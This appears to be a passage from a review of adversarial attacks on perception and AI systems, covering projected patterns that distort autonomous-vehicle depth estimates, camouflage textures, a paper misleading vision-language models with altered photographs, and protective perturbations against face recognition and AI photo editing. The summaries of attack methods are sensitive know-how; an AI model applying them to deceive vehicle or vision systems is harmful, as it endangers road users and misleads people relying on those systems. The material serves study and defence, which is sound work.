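*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, September 2026) described a test of this weakness on a real vehicle. Sara Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. An autonomous vehicle's perception system judged part of the car to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. Regular objects such as a striped fence can cause the error without an attacker.

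Katzir and Elovici's argument is weaker here because the ambiguity comes from the matching task, not from the position of one network's decision boundary. The pattern is also plainly visible and changes an estimated distance rather than a class, so it is not an adversarial example in the narrow sense.

Not every repeating pattern works. When *DepthVanish* simply repeated a pattern within a patch, the estimated distance was 7.1 metres, close to the true 7 metres. The Florida team found that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough, but its announcement gives no success rates. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) used an optimised camouflage texture that blends an object into its background. It reports that the attack remained effective under different lighting, weather and viewpoints, and caused a complete driving system to miss obstacles and plan faulty paths.

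The Florida team also developed defences. For conventional algorithms, a software change recognises repeated patterns and prevents the system from choosing a wrong match. For AI models, the team changed how they respond to such patterns, because it wanted to fix the cause instead of adding more training examples.

### Easier ways to attack

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, question whether real attackers would use small perturbations. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make changes people could not detect, and found no compelling example.

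Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to evade an automatic copyright filter, but viewers will put up with cropping or a large border. A spammer can design an image from scratch. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. A good prosthetic disguise is better than patterned glasses for impersonating somebody at a guarded entrance, because it also fools the guard. Gilmer and colleagues add that designers of self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, since signs sometimes blow over.

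This is a strong objection to using small-perturbation tests to measure security, but a weaker reason to predict that nobody will ever use such perturbations. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less visible attack can be easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone discovers it. A passer-by will report a fallen sign sooner than an odd sticker. Newer systems may also provide the missing example of an attacker who needs a small perturbation. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* misled commercial vision-language models with altered photographs. A person who asks such a model about a photograph can usually see it too, so an obvious change would give the attack away.

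### Perturbations that protect photographs

People who want to protect their own pictures have a reason to keep a perturbation faint. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways owners can use adversarial methods against unwanted AI systems. One is to add a perturbation to a photograph before posting it, so that face recognition fails. Others interfere with training on the picture or with attempts to edit it.

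The owner is in much the same position as Katzir and Elovici's attacker, because the owner usually cannot inspect the system that will process the image and has to choose the perturbation before posting. The other side can then compress, resize or clean the image. Zhang and colleagues find that researchers have tested most protections only against opponents who adapt little or not at all, and that evidence from outside controlled benchmarks is scarce.

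Even routine resizing can remove the protection. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied photographs of 10 megapixels or more, which AI editors first shrink to between about 0.25 and 4 megapixels. If an editor divides the width and height by 8, each new pixel is roughly an average of 64 old ones. Random changes of 4 levels out of 255 mostly cancel in that average, leaving a change of about half a level.

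Expectation over transformation helps here too, but it optimises the average over sizes, so the protection can still be weak at a particular size. Guo and colleagues' method, SRIM, tracks the size at which the protection is weakest and optimises for that size most often. They measured protection by using LPIPS to compare an AI edit of the protected photograph with the same edit of the original. Higher values mean the perturbation disrupted the edit more. The table gives averages over 160 photographs for one editor, with a budget of 4/255. Mist is an earlier protection method.

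| Protection | Width and height divided by 2 | By 4 | By 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mist, computed at one size | 0.222 | 0.168 | 0.097 |
| Mist, averaged over sizes | 0.323 | 0.307 | 0.192 |
| SRIM's objective, averaged over sizes | 0.473 | 0.518 | 0.382 |
| SRIM | 0.463 | 0.514 | 0.466 |

Most of the improvement over Mist comes from SRIM's objective, which pushes the editor's internal description of the photograph as far as possible from the original. Concentrating on the image size where the attack is weakest helps mainly at the smallest size.

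SRIM is much less robust to compression. On 40 photographs, its worst result over three sizes fell from 0.398 to 0.150 after ordinary JPEG compression, and to 0.077 when Guo and colleagues also added noise of 8/255. Someone who wants to edit a photograph can try several such treatments and needs only one to work. But if the perturbation stops working, the photograph is no more exposed than an unprotected one, so the owner loses little unless they posted it only because it seemed safe.
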